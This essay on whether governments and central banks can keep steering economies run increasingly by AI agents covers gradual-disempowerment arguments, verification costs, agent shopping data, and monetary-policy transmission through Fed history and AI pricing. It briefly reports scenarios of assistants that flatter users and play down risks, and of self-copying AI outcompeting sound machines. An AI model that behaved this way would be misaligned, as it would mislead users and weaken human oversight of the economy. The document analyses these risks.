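# Can humans keep the power to steer an economy increasingly run by AI agents?

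## What it means to steer an economy, and what AI agents change

Governments and central banks steer economies by watching prices, jobs and output, and intervening with taxes, interest rates, bans and other instruments when they judge that something is going wrong. They have done this for decades while only partly understanding the economies they steer, with some successes and some expensive failures. During that time, nearly everyone who reacted to their decisions was a person, such as a shopper, worker, trader or manager.

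That has begun to change with *AI agents*, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can act by themselves, for example by buying, selling or setting prices. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, describes an early example called Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025. Operator used a web browser much as a person does, by typing, clicking and scrolling. If such systems come to do much of the work and buying, it is unclear whether people will keep *steering power*, meaning the ability of human institutions to notice that the economy is moving against human interests and to change its course.

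### A loop of five steps

An authority steers an economy in a loop. It observes the economy, decides what to do, uses a lever, waits for the effects to spread, enforces the new rule against anyone who ignores it, and then observes again. A *lever* is any instrument a public institution uses to change economic behaviour, such as an interest rate, a tax, a cap, a ban or a trading halt.

Suppose a country wants its teenagers to drink less sugar. The health ministry learns of the problem from a survey that took a year to run and six months to process, so its data are already old. Ministers argue, parliament votes, and the next spring a tax of 20 cents a litre applies to every drink with more than five grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. The bottler pays the tax and raises its wholesale price, the supermarket raises the shelf price, and a fifteen-year-old sees the new price and buys water instead.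 Economists use the term *transmission* for the chain of reactions through which a change in a policy lever reaches prices, jobs and incomes. It can fail at any link, for instance if the supermarket absorbs the tax. Meanwhile inspectors buy bottles, test them and fine the bottlers who lied on the label. Three or four years may pass between the first rise in sugar consumption and the first fall. This delay between a change in the economy and the effect of the response to it is called the *lag*.

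This arrangement is a *feedback loop*, a chain in which an effect acts back on its own cause and either damps or amplifies it. Steering usually aims to damp. A long lag can prevent this, because a ministry working from old surveys may keep raising the tax after consumption has fallen. The ministry might also announce a *policy rule*, a systematic way of responding to what it observes, such as adding one cent of tax for every percentage point by which consumption exceeds a target. Bottlers can then plan around the rule, which may help or hinder the policy.

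Drinks makers will also plan around the policy. Suppose they cut their recipes to 4.9 grams of sugar. The health ministry may be pleased, but a treasury that forecast its revenue from last year's sales will collect less than it expected. This illustrates the *Lucas critique*, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that past patterns of behaviour cannot predict the effect of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Suppose also that the ministry judges its success by the share of drinks under five grams. That share will soon be high, even if teenagers have switched to sweets. This illustrates *Goodhart's law*, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority uses it for control.

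Some levers require less foresight. A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far too fast, so nobody has to decide on the day whether to stop it. A *binding cap* is a legal limit on a measured quantity that holds whatever the regulated parties expect or prefer. In the example, it would be a maximum amount of sugar per bottle. Regulators can use a cap without knowing how shoppers respond to prices, but they need honest measurement and inspectors.

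If the household, the supermarket and the bottler each have an AI agent, parts of the loop may work better. The household's agent can compare every shop at once and react to 20 cents that a tired parent would miss. But if the parent told the agent to reorder the usual, it pays the higher price without the parent noticing, and the tax only worked because somebody noticed it. The bottler's agent can also search the tax code for gaps in an afternoon, while the ministry still has its eighteen-month survey. Agents could therefore strengthen or weaken a given lever, depending on what people tell them to do and how faithfully they do it.

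### The argument for drift

A larger worry is that AI could undermine the reasons economies need so little steering to feed and clothe people. *Drift* is a gradual shift in what the economy produces, away from what people want, without anyone choosing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could cause drift even if no AI system ever seeks power.

They start from the idea that the economy serves people partly because it depends on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Human wants therefore drive most of the demand, and human work provides a large part of the supply. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody pays for her work.

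People influence such an economy deliberately through strikes, boycotts, donations, buying according to their values or refusing to work in an industry they dislike. They also influence it unintentionally by shopping and going to work. Kulveit and colleagues consider this unintentional influence more important, and hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. AI labour would weaken both. A harmful industry that struggles to recruit people could use machines instead. Strikers lose their leverage when their employer can replace them with AI. Households without wages have little money to spend or withhold. The 70% and the 60% are therefore not separate safeguards, because wages pay for much of the consumption, and losing the labour share would put the consumer share at risk too.

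Competition is the main reason people would give up control to AI agents. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses ground to one that does not. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers of people also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll contributions, which have few equivalents for AI. Finally, workers who expect machines to take over a task stop training for it, which makes the machines more necessary. This creates an amplifying feedback loop even though no one in it is behaving unreasonably. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture and to politics, where they expect states to neglect citizens whose work the state no longer needs.

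They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay wealthy or get wealthier, through capital ownership or government payments, but command a shrinking part of the economy. For example, if the economy grows twentyfold while the human share of spending falls from 70% to 7%, people spend twice as much as before, but the other 93% of spending serves purposes other than theirs. GDP and living standards have both risen, so an authority that relies on those figures would not notice a problem. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by standard measures. AI-run activities outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and firms stop maintaining supply chains for human goods because other customers pay better. Entertainment might still be nearly free. The example above could easily turn into this second outcome. If the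 prices of food, housing and energy triple while human spending doubles, people can afford less of them than they could at the start.

### Who gets the income, and who spends it

The researcher Tom Davidson found the economic part of this argument unconvincing as stated. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could still have income without wages. Say that of every 100 dollars the economy earns, 60 go to workers and 40 to owners of capital. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, all 100 go to the owners, who are people. Competition does not obviously change this, since an investor can let an AI system manage a fortune unsupervised and still own it. If AI systems did earn wages, Davidson expects their numbers to grow until those wages fell to the cost of running them, and governments could tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

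Davidson does expect economic power to concentrate heavily, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. He guesses that *all* humans losing power, even though engineers have succeeded in making AI do what people want, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend). He calls the notes very rough and wrote them in a couple of days, so the factor of ten deserves little weight. His point about ownership is stronger, and it means that Kulveit and colleagues need a further premise to get from "people earn no wages" to "people have no influence". It is less comforting for people who own no shares, because they would depend on taxes and transfers, and therefore on whether public institutions can still tax the new owners.

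Davidson also argues that people will have time to respond to a gradual problem, with AI's help, as the symptoms appear. This seems right for absolute disempowerment, where the symptoms include hunger, but more doubtful for relative disempowerment, where the standard statistics look good throughout.

One candidate for the missing premise is that AI systems acquire property of their own. Another, which Davidson develops when he tries to make the best case for the paper, is that people keep the property but leave the decisions to systems that represent them badly. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models for sale. In his scenario, customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. The people who want truthful AI are also the least eager to deploy it, so their share of wealth shrinks. Davidson found this more convincing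 than he had expected, but he was still far from convinced.

Hadfield and Koh examine what happens to markets when AI agents slightly misjudge what their users want. Nobody can specify their preferences completely, for the same reason that no contract covers every contingency, so an agent that shops for a person will sometimes buy the wrong thing. The person gets a worse basket of goods, and the errors can also distort prices, which normally reflect what people want more and what they want less. Prices still reflect this if each buyer is small and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. But if the agents of a million households all lean towards the same marketplace, the errors don't cancel out, and prices no longer reflect relative wants. A tax, or any other policy that relies on prices, would then work through these distorted prices.

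The effect need not be bad for consumers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which the agents' distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes. In a much more pessimistic model they also cite, by Ely and Szentes, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines, and some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one. If the market cannot perfectly tell mutants from sound machines, the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium, all activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. The model therefore ends in absolute disempowerment, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that the mutants can pass for sound machines.

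### The cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) examines how well people can tell good machine work from bad. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In the paper's model, the cost to automate a task, *c<sub>A</sub>*, falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify the result, *c<sub>H</sub>*, depends on human time and experience and falls slowly if at all. Catalini, Hui and Wu call the gap between these costs the measurability gap, and it consists of work that agents can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check. Every task falls into one of four zones.

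| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

On this account, chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first because a person can judge the output in seconds. Longer tasks take longer to check. A manager who asks an agent to run purchasing for a quarter may need weeks to find out whether it did well, and a rival who skips the check saves those weeks. Deploying unverified agents is then profitable for each firm, while the risk of hidden failures falls on everyone. The result is a "Hollow Economy", where measured output is high but little of it is useful. This is Goodhart's law across a whole economy, with agents satisfying the metrics but missing what people meant by them.

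Catalini and colleagues also expect fewer people to be competent to check AI's work. Junior staff become experts by doing the routine work that firms automate first, and senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. If firms use AI to check AI, systems with the same blind spots will approve each other's mistakes.

This result is theoretical and depends on *c<sub>H</sub>* staying high, which it surely will not for some tasks. A laboratory can measure the sugar in a bottle cheaply, whether a person or a machine wrote the recipe. Checking whether a pricing agent treated its customers fairly costs far more. An authority has some freedom to choose which questions its rules depend on, and the model implies that it has good reason to prefer those that are cheap to check. To make checking worth someone's while, Catalini and colleagues propose making firms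 liable for rare but severe failures of their agents and funding the infrastructure for verification as a public good.

### How much AI agents do today

The discussion so far has considered what would happen if people delegated a great deal. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) accepts that AI will transform society but argues that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor took a related line in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. If they are right, a ministry with an eighteen-month survey is less badly placed than it seems, because what it is trying to observe also changes slowly. Kapoor and colleagues still think institutions need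 serious reform. Their view also concerns how fast drift happens and doesn't settle its direction. Competition could push firms the same way over forty years as over four, though forty years would allow many more turns of the loop.

The American shopping season of November 2026 offers some evidence of how fast buying is moving to AI agents, though the published figures count different things. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% in a year and 1,373% in two. Those visits came from people who clicked a link in an AI assistant and then did their own buying. Orders placed by an agent are much rarer. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) put them at less than 1% of Black Friday and Cyber Monday transactions. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future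 of Shopping* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million of them over the long weekend. That equals about one dollar for every 2,000 of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe handled over the same days in 2025.

*Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by Forter, a company that approves orders for online merchants, shows 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 season. The multiple is so large mainly because the 2025 figure was close to zero, so it is a poor guide to 2027. Still, if Stripe's share grew by the same factor once more, it would reach about a tenth of all payments, so the present share rules out very little. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology". *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults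 have used AI for some shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle the transaction. Retailers had spent the year preparing their sites for agents, so on this evidence the bottleneck was shoppers' wariness, much as Kapoor and colleagues would predict.

For steering, the concentration and visibility of agent orders in Forter's count matter more than the totals. In the last full week of November, Meta's agent Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network, xAI's Grok 19% and OpenAI's ChatGPT 18%. Hadfield and Koh's condition that errors be independent looks fragile when three products place nine in ten agent orders, although the amounts are still far too small to move prices. Some agents check out through a special protocol, in which the shop knowingly lets a machine handle the checkout, while others fill in the forms on the shop's ordinary web pages as a customer would. The ordinary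 pages accounted for 15% of agent orders in early September and 80% by late November, a shift that would have made it harder for a statistical office to measure how much of retail trade was machine buying.

Delegation in pricing and trading is older. Hadfield and Koh note that algorithms already set prices on digital platforms, and Kulveit and colleagues list trading and logistics among the choices that people have partly handed over. Much of this software is narrower than an AI agent in the sense used here, since it adjusts one price or executes one kind of order and does not plan. The extent of delegation is least clear in management. OpenAI's five-stage scheme for AI development, which Hadfield and Koh describe, places agents at stage three and systems that can function as entire organisations at stage five. Decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment fall between those stages, and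 they don't pass through a payment network where somebody could count them. This gap matters because the drift argument depends at least as much on who allocates resources inside firms as on who makes household purchases.

### Open markets and separate ones

So far, agents have mostly entered the same markets as everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues (2025) treat this as one of several possibilities in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They classify economies of AI agents by whether they emerge on their own or are deliberately designed, and by how permeable their boundary with the human economy is. Agents spend real money in real shops if the boundary is fully permeable, but if it is closed, they might trade computing time with one another for credits that no shop accepts.

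If agents' trading becomes unstable, a boundary that seals off their market keeps the instability from harming people's jobs and savings before anyone understands it. But an agent in a fully sealed market cannot buy things for people outside it. Intermediate designs could let money and goods cross at a few points where an authority can count, slow or stop them. The checkout protocols already resemble such points in one way, because the shop knows it is dealing with a machine.

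Tomašev and colleagues think the default is an economy that is both unplanned and permeable, because changing the boundary is a collective action problem. Everyone might prefer more separation, but no one gains by separating alone. Forter, for example, warns merchants against blocking all automated browsers, because that turns away customers who shop through agents on the busiest days of the year. A shop that shuts agents out on its own loses sales to competitors, so a boundary probably has to come from a public authority or an agreement among the large platforms. It would also be much easier to draw while agents place one dollar in 2,000 of orders than after households and suppliers have come to rely on them, when shutting agents out would also interrupt grocery supplies.

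## Interest rates and the American disinflation of 1979 to 1983

A central bank can raise a firm's borrowing costs without knowing whether people or AI agents run the firm. It changes the interest rate on overnight loans between banks, and the change spreads to most people who borrow, save or own shares. In the United States, the central bank is the Federal Reserve, or Fed, and this rate is called the *federal funds rate*. The Fed moves the rate by making reserves, the money that banks hold at the Fed, scarcer or more plentiful. It has this power because banks as a group can get more reserves only from the Fed. The Fed used this power most aggressively between 1979 and 1982, under its chairman Paul Volcker.

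### What the Federal Reserve did

In the 1960s and 1970s many central banks put growth and low unemployment ahead of stable prices. Schnabel (2026), in a speech for the European Central Bank (ECB), described how inflation then rose sharply and forced them to tighten policy aggressively. Poor information made things worse. Romer and Romer (2004), in *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks*, report that Fed officials in the early 1970s believed inflation hardly responded to idle workers and factories, which implied that raising rates would reduce employment and do very little to lower inflation. For much of the decade the Fed's staff also overestimated how far unemployment could fall before it pushed prices up.

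By 1979 consumer prices were rising by about 11% a year, and unemployment was just under 6%. In October the Fed announced that it would aim for a set quantity of reserves and let the federal funds rate adjust. The rate climbed from about 11% in September to nearly 18% the following April. A short recession followed, and the Fed eased so abruptly that the rate halved by July 1980, although inflation was still in double figures. Romer and Romer calculate that in April alone the Fed eased by 3.2 percentage points more than its own forecasts would normally have led it to. The Fed then tightened again, and the rate was 19% in January 1981 and again in July.

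The second recession, which began that summer, was much deeper. Inflation fell to about 6% in 1982 and 3% in 1983. Unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982, when 12 million Americans were looking for work, roughly twice as many as in 1979. Employers had cut nearly three million jobs in a year and a half.

The Fed had twice before chosen to accept lost output for lower inflation, in 1969 and 1973–74, and inflation had come back each time. A common explanation for why the third attempt led to so much lost output is that people had learned from the first two. Nobody could legally escape the higher interest rate, but firms and unions that expected the Fed to give up again kept writing large increases into their prices and wage contracts, and they changed their minds only after mass unemployment.

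### Measuring what a rate change does

We can't tell from this history how much of the disinflation the Fed caused. Oil prices rose sharply in 1979 and fell gradually after 1981, and that fall would have lowered inflation anyway. More generally, interest rates respond to the economy as well as affecting it. The Fed usually cuts rates when it sees a recession coming. If the recession then arrives, a researcher who simply compares rates with output will find that cuts precede recessions, and may conclude that cuts are useless or even harmful.

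Romer and Romer dealt with this in two steps. They first used the records of the Fed's policy committee and internal memos to establish what federal funds rate the committee intended at each meeting from 1969 to 1996. This removed movements in the market rate that the committee had not chosen. They then estimated how the committee normally reacted to the growth and inflation forecasts that Fed staff had prepared for each meeting. They defined a shock as the part of each intended change that the forecasts could not explain.

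These shocks come from officials' theories, political pressure, worries about the dollar, and the personalities in the room, so they aren't strictly random. But they are not reactions to news about where the economy is heading, so what happens afterwards is more likely to be their effect. The forecasts explained only 28% of the variation in intended rate changes, which left many shocks to study. The correction matters for 1977 and 1978, when policy looked tight because the federal funds rate was rising. The Fed was forecasting fast growth and high inflation, and it raised the rate by less than it usually would have in response. Romer and Romer therefore count policy in those years as expansionary.

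Romer and Romer estimate that industrial production starts to fall about five months after an upward shock of one percentage point. It is 4.3% lower after roughly two years, with a confidence interval from 1.4% to 7.0%, and then recovers. Prices barely move for 22 months, then fall steadily relative to where they would have been, and are 6% lower after four years. When Romer and Romer ran the same calculation with the ordinary federal funds rate, a rate rise appeared to raise prices throughout the four years. The forecasts help to remove this kind of implausible result.

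Other researchers use financial markets to find the surprises. Traders buy and sell futures contracts whose value depends on the federal funds rate in coming months, so the price reflects what traders expect the Fed to do. If the price jumps in a short window around a Fed announcement, the announcement almost certainly caused the jump, and the size of the jump measures the surprise. The weakness of this method is that the Fed may know things that traders don't. Traders may take a surprise rate rise as a sign that the economy is stronger than they thought, and the researcher then measures the effect of this good news along with the effect of more expensive credit.

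*Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation*, Ramey's 2016 survey, puts the leading estimates on a common scale. Each row below gives the largest fall in output after a shock that raises the federal funds rate by one percentage point at its peak.

| Method | Data from | Largest fall in output | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard statistical model, with assumptions about timing | 1965–1995 | 0.7% | 2 years |
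| Model restricted only by the expected direction of price and interest-rate effects | 1965–1996 | No clear fall | – |
| Fed intentions, corrected for forecasts | 1970–1996 | 4.3% | 2 years |
| The same shocks, with more robust methods | 1970–1996 | 2% | 18 months |
| Market surprises | 1988–2008 | 5% | 23 months |
| Market surprises, in a different model | 1979–2012 | 2.2% | 18 months |

The economist Olivier Coibion explained some of this disagreement when he found that the 4.3% figure depends heavily on the years 1979 to 1982 and on how many past months the calculation includes. When Romer and Romer left out October 1979 to May 1981, they got 3.4%. Coibion settled on a fall of 2–3%.

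Ramey's own estimates run from 0.2% to 2.2%, and they become less plausible with newer data. In samples that start in the 1980s, several standard methods imply that a rate rise *stimulates* the economy at first. She doubts that the economy has really changed in this way. She thinks the Fed now responds so systematically to economic conditions that true shocks are rare, and that what researchers label as shocks is mostly the Fed's superior information and noise. She therefore still puts most trust in historical case studies and in statistics that exclude recent decades. A reasonable reading is that a one-point shock lowers output by roughly 1–4% within two years, and that prices take longer to respond.

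Her explanation implies that a central bank with a good policy rule makes few of the accidental rate changes from which anyone could learn how rates affect the economy. If AI agents change those effects, the Fed will have little new evidence of it, and the best old evidence comes from a time when people set almost every price. The long lag before prices respond makes this more serious, because it adds to the risk of moving rates too far.

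### From the policy rate to household spending

If the Fed raises its rate by one percentage point, the most obvious effect is on borrowing. Banks pay more for funds and charge more for mortgages, car loans and business credit, so a builder who could only just afford to put up a block of flats cancels it. How much more the builder pays also depends on the lender. *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu, 2026) cites evidence that online banks pass on about 0.3 percentage points more of each one-point change to depositors than traditional banks do. AI agents that moved households' savings every morning to the account with the best rate would probably push all banks to pass on more of each change, strengthening this effect of the Fed's rate changes.

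Asset prices react fastest. Weber (2017), summarising work by Ben Bernanke and Kenneth Kuttner, reports that a surprise quarter-point cut in interest rates raises the S&P 500 share index by about 1% within minutes, and that the gain lasts. A surprise rise has the opposite effect. Shareholders then feel poorer and spend less, and firms find it harder to raise money.

Interest rates also work through the exchange rate. Higher American rates attract foreign savings, which pushes up the dollar, makes imports cheaper and reduces exporters' sales. Romer and Romer note that in late 1984 and early 1985 the Fed's committee repeatedly gave the strength of the dollar as a reason for easing. The Fed can start this process with words alone. *Three Lessons from Jackson Hole for Governments and Central Banks* (Angeloni, 2026) describes a speech in August 2026 by the new Fed chair, Kevin Warsh, who stressed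 the Fed's duty to curb inflation but did not discuss interest rates. The dollar strengthened and bond yields rose.

Economists long thought that households responded mainly to the interest rate itself. Older models treat all households as a single household that can borrow and save freely. Its spending grows at the rate (*r* − *ρ*)/*γ*, where *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is the household's impatience and *γ* is its dislike of uneven spending. If *r* jumps above *ρ* and the gap then closes at a speed *η*, spending immediately falls by 1/(*γη*) percent for each percentage point of the jump. With *γ* = 1 and *η* = 1 per year, which closes half the gap in about eight months, a one-point rise cuts spending by 1%. The household postpones purchases because saving earns more, not because it is poorer in any important sense.

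Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018) argue in *Monetary Policy According to HANK* that real households don't behave like this. (HANK, or "heterogeneous agent New Keynesian", models include many different households. "Agent" here means a decision-maker.) Between a quarter and a third of American households have almost no money they can get at quickly and face high borrowing costs, so they can't put off buying groceries to earn another percentage point of interest. Wealthier households have savings, but a higher rate also gives them more interest income to spend, which offsets much of their reason to delay spending.

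Most households do change their spending when their income changes. Studies of one-off government payments find that people spend about 25% of a small payment within three months. When Kaplan and colleagues built a model with realistic differences in wealth, the direct effect of interest rates on spending was always small. Monetary policy in the model worked only to the extent that it changed households' disposable income, mainly by changing the demand for labour. After the builder cancels the flats, an electrician loses her job and stops eating out, and the café near her home cuts its waiters' hours. On this account, the unemployment of 1982 was part of how high interest rates reduced spending.

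A central bank has less precise control when its policy works through wages rather than through the interest rate alone. The result then depends on how employers hire and fire and on what the treasury does, as well as on the rate the bank sets. Higher rates also increase the government's interest payments, which it eventually has to cover through higher taxes, lower transfers or more debt.

### If wages become a smaller share of income

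The argument for drift predicts that AI will reduce labour's share of income. Alves, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *A Further Look at the Propagation of Monetary Policy Shocks in HANK*, give a formula that helps to show what this would do to the labour income channel. If a rate change alters total income by *dY*, the resulting change in spending is

*dC* = (average *MPC* + covariance of *MPC* and exposure) × *dY*.

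*MPC*, the marginal propensity to consume, is the part of an extra dollar that a household spends. Exposure is how strongly a household's income moves with total income. Both the average and the covariance give more weight to households with more income. The formula implies that a fall in income reduces spending more if it hits households with a high MPC.

Suppose wage earners spend 25 cents of an extra dollar within three months, while owners of capital spend 5 cents, and that both incomes fall by the same percentage. With wages at 60% of income, about their share today, a one-dollar fall in total income cuts spending by 17 cents. With wages at 20%, it cuts spending by only 9 cents. The café's waiters then lose fewer hours, and each later effect in the chain is smaller too. These numbers are illustrative, but a lower wage share will shrink the cut in spending as long as workers spend more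 of an extra dollar than owners do.

Monetary policy need not weaken if wages play a smaller role, because other channels could take over. Alves and colleagues changed their model so that firms found it costly to adjust their stock of machines and buildings. Wages then moved less after a rate cut and share prices moved more, but total consumption responded about as much as before. More of the gains went to wealthy shareholders, and a central bank in an economy with few wages would have to rely on that group's spending to help everybody else. The model's households still earned wages, so the result may not hold after a fall as steep as the one in the example.

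Tom Davidson suggests that government payments could replace wages. A rate rise would then not reduce the income of households living on those payments unless the government let the payments fall. The government's response already matters a great deal. Of all the features that Alves and colleagues varied, assumptions about taxes, transfers and public spending changed the result most, in some cases doubling the response of consumption. If households lived mainly on transfers, the legislature would largely decide how much interest rates affected their spending.

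Before any of this happens, the labour channel might become harsher. Lane, an ECB board member, warned in the speech *AI and monetary policy* (2026) that AI could intensify job losses in a recession because it offers employers a substitute for labour. A firm that dismisses bookkeepers in a downturn may find that it never needs to replace them. A rate rise would then destroy jobs at least as effectively as in 1981, but a later cut would bring back fewer of them. According to Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026), lower rates can help workers move into new jobs faster, but they can do little about structural joblessness, where the economy no longer needs the skills that people have.

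### When software sets the prices

Prices respond slowly in Romer and Romer's estimates in large part because many firms rarely change them. A hotel chain that prints its prices once a year cannot cut them when higher interest rates keep customers at home in March, so rooms stand empty and it sends cleaners home. If software cuts prices overnight instead, more rooms fill and more cleaners keep their shifts, so the same fall in demand lowers prices with fewer job losses.

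Lenzu, an economist at the New York Fed, sets out the standard formula for how strongly firms' costs feed into inflation:

*λ* = [(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] × (1 − *βθ*) × (1 − *Ω*) × *Θ*.

Here *θ* is the share of firms that leave their prices unchanged in a given quarter, and *β* is the weight they put on the future. *Ω* measures how closely firms follow their competitors' prices, and *Θ* measures how far costs across the economy rise and fall together. Setting *Ω* = 0 and *Θ* = 1 leaves out the last two effects. With *β* = 0.99, *λ* is then about 0.09 if prices last a year on average (*θ* = 0.75). If they last six months (*θ* = 0.5), *λ* is about 0.51, which makes inflation nearly six times as sensitive to costs.

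Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy of the Bank of England cite evidence in their review, *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks*, that the time American retail prices stay fixed roughly halved in a decade. They expect new pricing technology to steepen the *Phillips curve*, the relation between inflation and economic activity. A steeper curve lets a central bank reduce inflation with a smaller rise in unemployment, which would have been very welcome in 1981. A steeper curve is a disadvantage when the problem is unemployment, because more of the effect of a rate cut goes into higher prices and less into new jobs.

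The best direct evidence comes from a San Francisco Fed paper, *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (Avaradi, Liu and Zhao, May 2026), which examines whether prices respond more to monetary policy in industries that use more AI pricing. No dataset records which firms use AI pricing, so Avaradi, Liu and Zhao searched online job advertisements for jobs that required AI skills, such as machine learning, and mentioned "pricing" in the title, required skills or description. These AI pricing jobs rose from 0.12% of all pricing jobs in 2010 to 3% in 2025. Over the same period, pricing jobs of all kinds fell by about 40% as a share of all jobs, perhaps because software replaced some of the people who set prices.

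They totaled publicly traded firms' job advertisements by industry and combined them with industry price indexes and market surprises around Fed announcements. They then compared price changes over the following three years in industries with more and less AI pricing. Two years after an unexpected rise of one percentage point in the federal funds rate, prices had fallen by an extra 0.17% in an industry whose share of AI pricing jobs was one standard deviation (1.7 percentage points) above average. The gap was largest after about ten quarters.

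Avaradi and colleagues call the effect statistically significant but economically small. The evidence for it is also indirect, because a firm that rents pricing software from a supplier may never advertise a pricing job, and industries that hire AI specialists differ from others in many ways. The surprises all date from 2010 to 2019, before AI agents like today's existed. Each extra percentage point in the share of pricing jobs that involve AI goes with an extra price fall of 0.1%. If that relationship held until the share reached half, the extra fall would be about 5%, nearly as much as the whole effect on prices that Romer and Romer found. Nothing in the data supports a projection that far, but it shows why a small effect at a 3% share is little reassurance about what happens as that share grows.

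*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the journal article behind the method, counted 24,461 advertisements for AI pricing jobs between 2010 and early 2024, out of about 2.7 million for pricing jobs. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to place them, so AI may affect a greater share of sales than of firms. The share of AI pricing jobs peaked at 1.5% in 2021, half the level that Avaradi and colleagues give for 2025. Either adoption sped up after the article's data ended or the two counts differ in coverage. Adams and colleagues also found that the share prices of adopting firms react more strongly to monetary surprises, even after accounting for how often firms change their prices, so faster repricing does not fully explain the difference. In their model, AI also helps firms learn what each customer will pay, which makes their profits more sensitive to demand.

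Lenzu is less sure than the Bank of England staff that the Phillips curve will steepen. AI lowers *θ*, but it may also raise *Ω*, because software can track competitors' prices closely and may even learn to keep prices high together. Firms that match each other's prices respond less to their own costs, so inflation responds less to costs too. Better scheduling and stock control could also flatten the curve by letting firms produce more without pushing up unit costs. With a flatter curve, reducing inflation would take a larger loss of output than in the past. The San Francisco result favours steepening, but only modestly and for an older kind of software.

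Inflation is also harder to measure when prices change more often. Savagar and colleagues point out that statisticians who sample shop prices once a month miss most of the changes an algorithm makes. Posted prices may also differ from what people pay after personal discounts. If an agent negotiates a different price for every household, it isn't obvious which price belongs in the index. Statistical offices have started to use supermarket scanner data, which record what customers paid. That should help more with groceries than with services that each customer buys on different terms.

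### Inflation since 2021

The latest American inflation began in 2021, and the Fed's response is weak evidence that interest rates work better than they used to. The Fed raised its rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by the summer of 2023. Annual consumer price inflation fell from a peak of 9% to about 3%, while unemployment stayed below 4%. Faster repricing may have contributed a little, but an extra price fall of 0.17% for each percentage point of surprise rate increase cannot explain much of the fall in inflation. Recovering supply chains and the public's expectation that inflation would come down are more likely explanations, and a central bank cannot count on either.

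In September 2026, Angeloni noted that inflation had been above the Fed's 2% target for five years. AI is now adding to inflationary pressure, since data centres compete with the rest of the economy for equipment, electricity and skilled workers. Lenzu reports that investment by five large technology companies was growing by more than 65% a year in late 2025, compared with 9% for the other firms in the S&P 500. These companies are spending because they expect returns, and any extra output that might lower prices would come later.

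For a long time interest rates barely affected investment in data centres, because the technology companies paid for it out of profits. In late 2025 they borrowed over $100 billion in three months, so the Fed now has more influence over the building of data centres than it used to. But it can only make borrowing more expensive for everyone, and a rate high enough to slow the data centres would also stop blocks of flats from being built. The interest rate affects total spending, so it is a poor tool for countering a shift in whose wants that spending serves.

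Lane's speech explains why central bankers find it hard to say whether AI warrants higher or lower interest rates. If households expect AI to make them richer, they may spend more now and push inflation up. If they fear for their jobs, they will save. If most of the gains go to owners of capital, demand may grow less, because richer people tend to save more of their income. Lane concludes that the net effect on the *natural rate*, the interest rate that balances saving and investment, is uncertain, and recommends that policy depend on incoming data. Warsh, by Angeloni's account, considers the latest data imprecise and misleading and prefers to interpret underlying trends. Angeloni replies that policymakers still have to test every trend against new data, and the Fed has in effect accepted that it needs better information. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* describes a Fed task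 force whose job is to assess the economic impact of AI and other general-purpose technologies.

Lenzu expects AI to change the lags between a central bank's decisions and their effects. Some would shorten, as prices and expectations react faster, and others would lengthen, as firms spend years reorganising before AI makes them more productive. A central bank that relied on past lags would then make systematic errors, and those errors would spread faster. He also describes a form of stagflation in which disruption from adopting AI raises costs while share prices depend on gains that have not yet arrived. Higher interest rates would restrain prices but could bring down the stock market, while lower rates would support the stock market but could push prices up.

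Job losses would pose the hardest version of this problem. If AI displaces a million office workers, the Fed will have to judge within months whether lower interest rates can get them back to work. If it wrongly treats the losses as structural, people who could have found jobs will stay unemployed. If it wrongly treats them as cyclical and cuts rates, the cuts will mostly raise prices, and sooner than in the 1970s because software will be setting those prices.

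## Money targets in Britain and the Lucas critique

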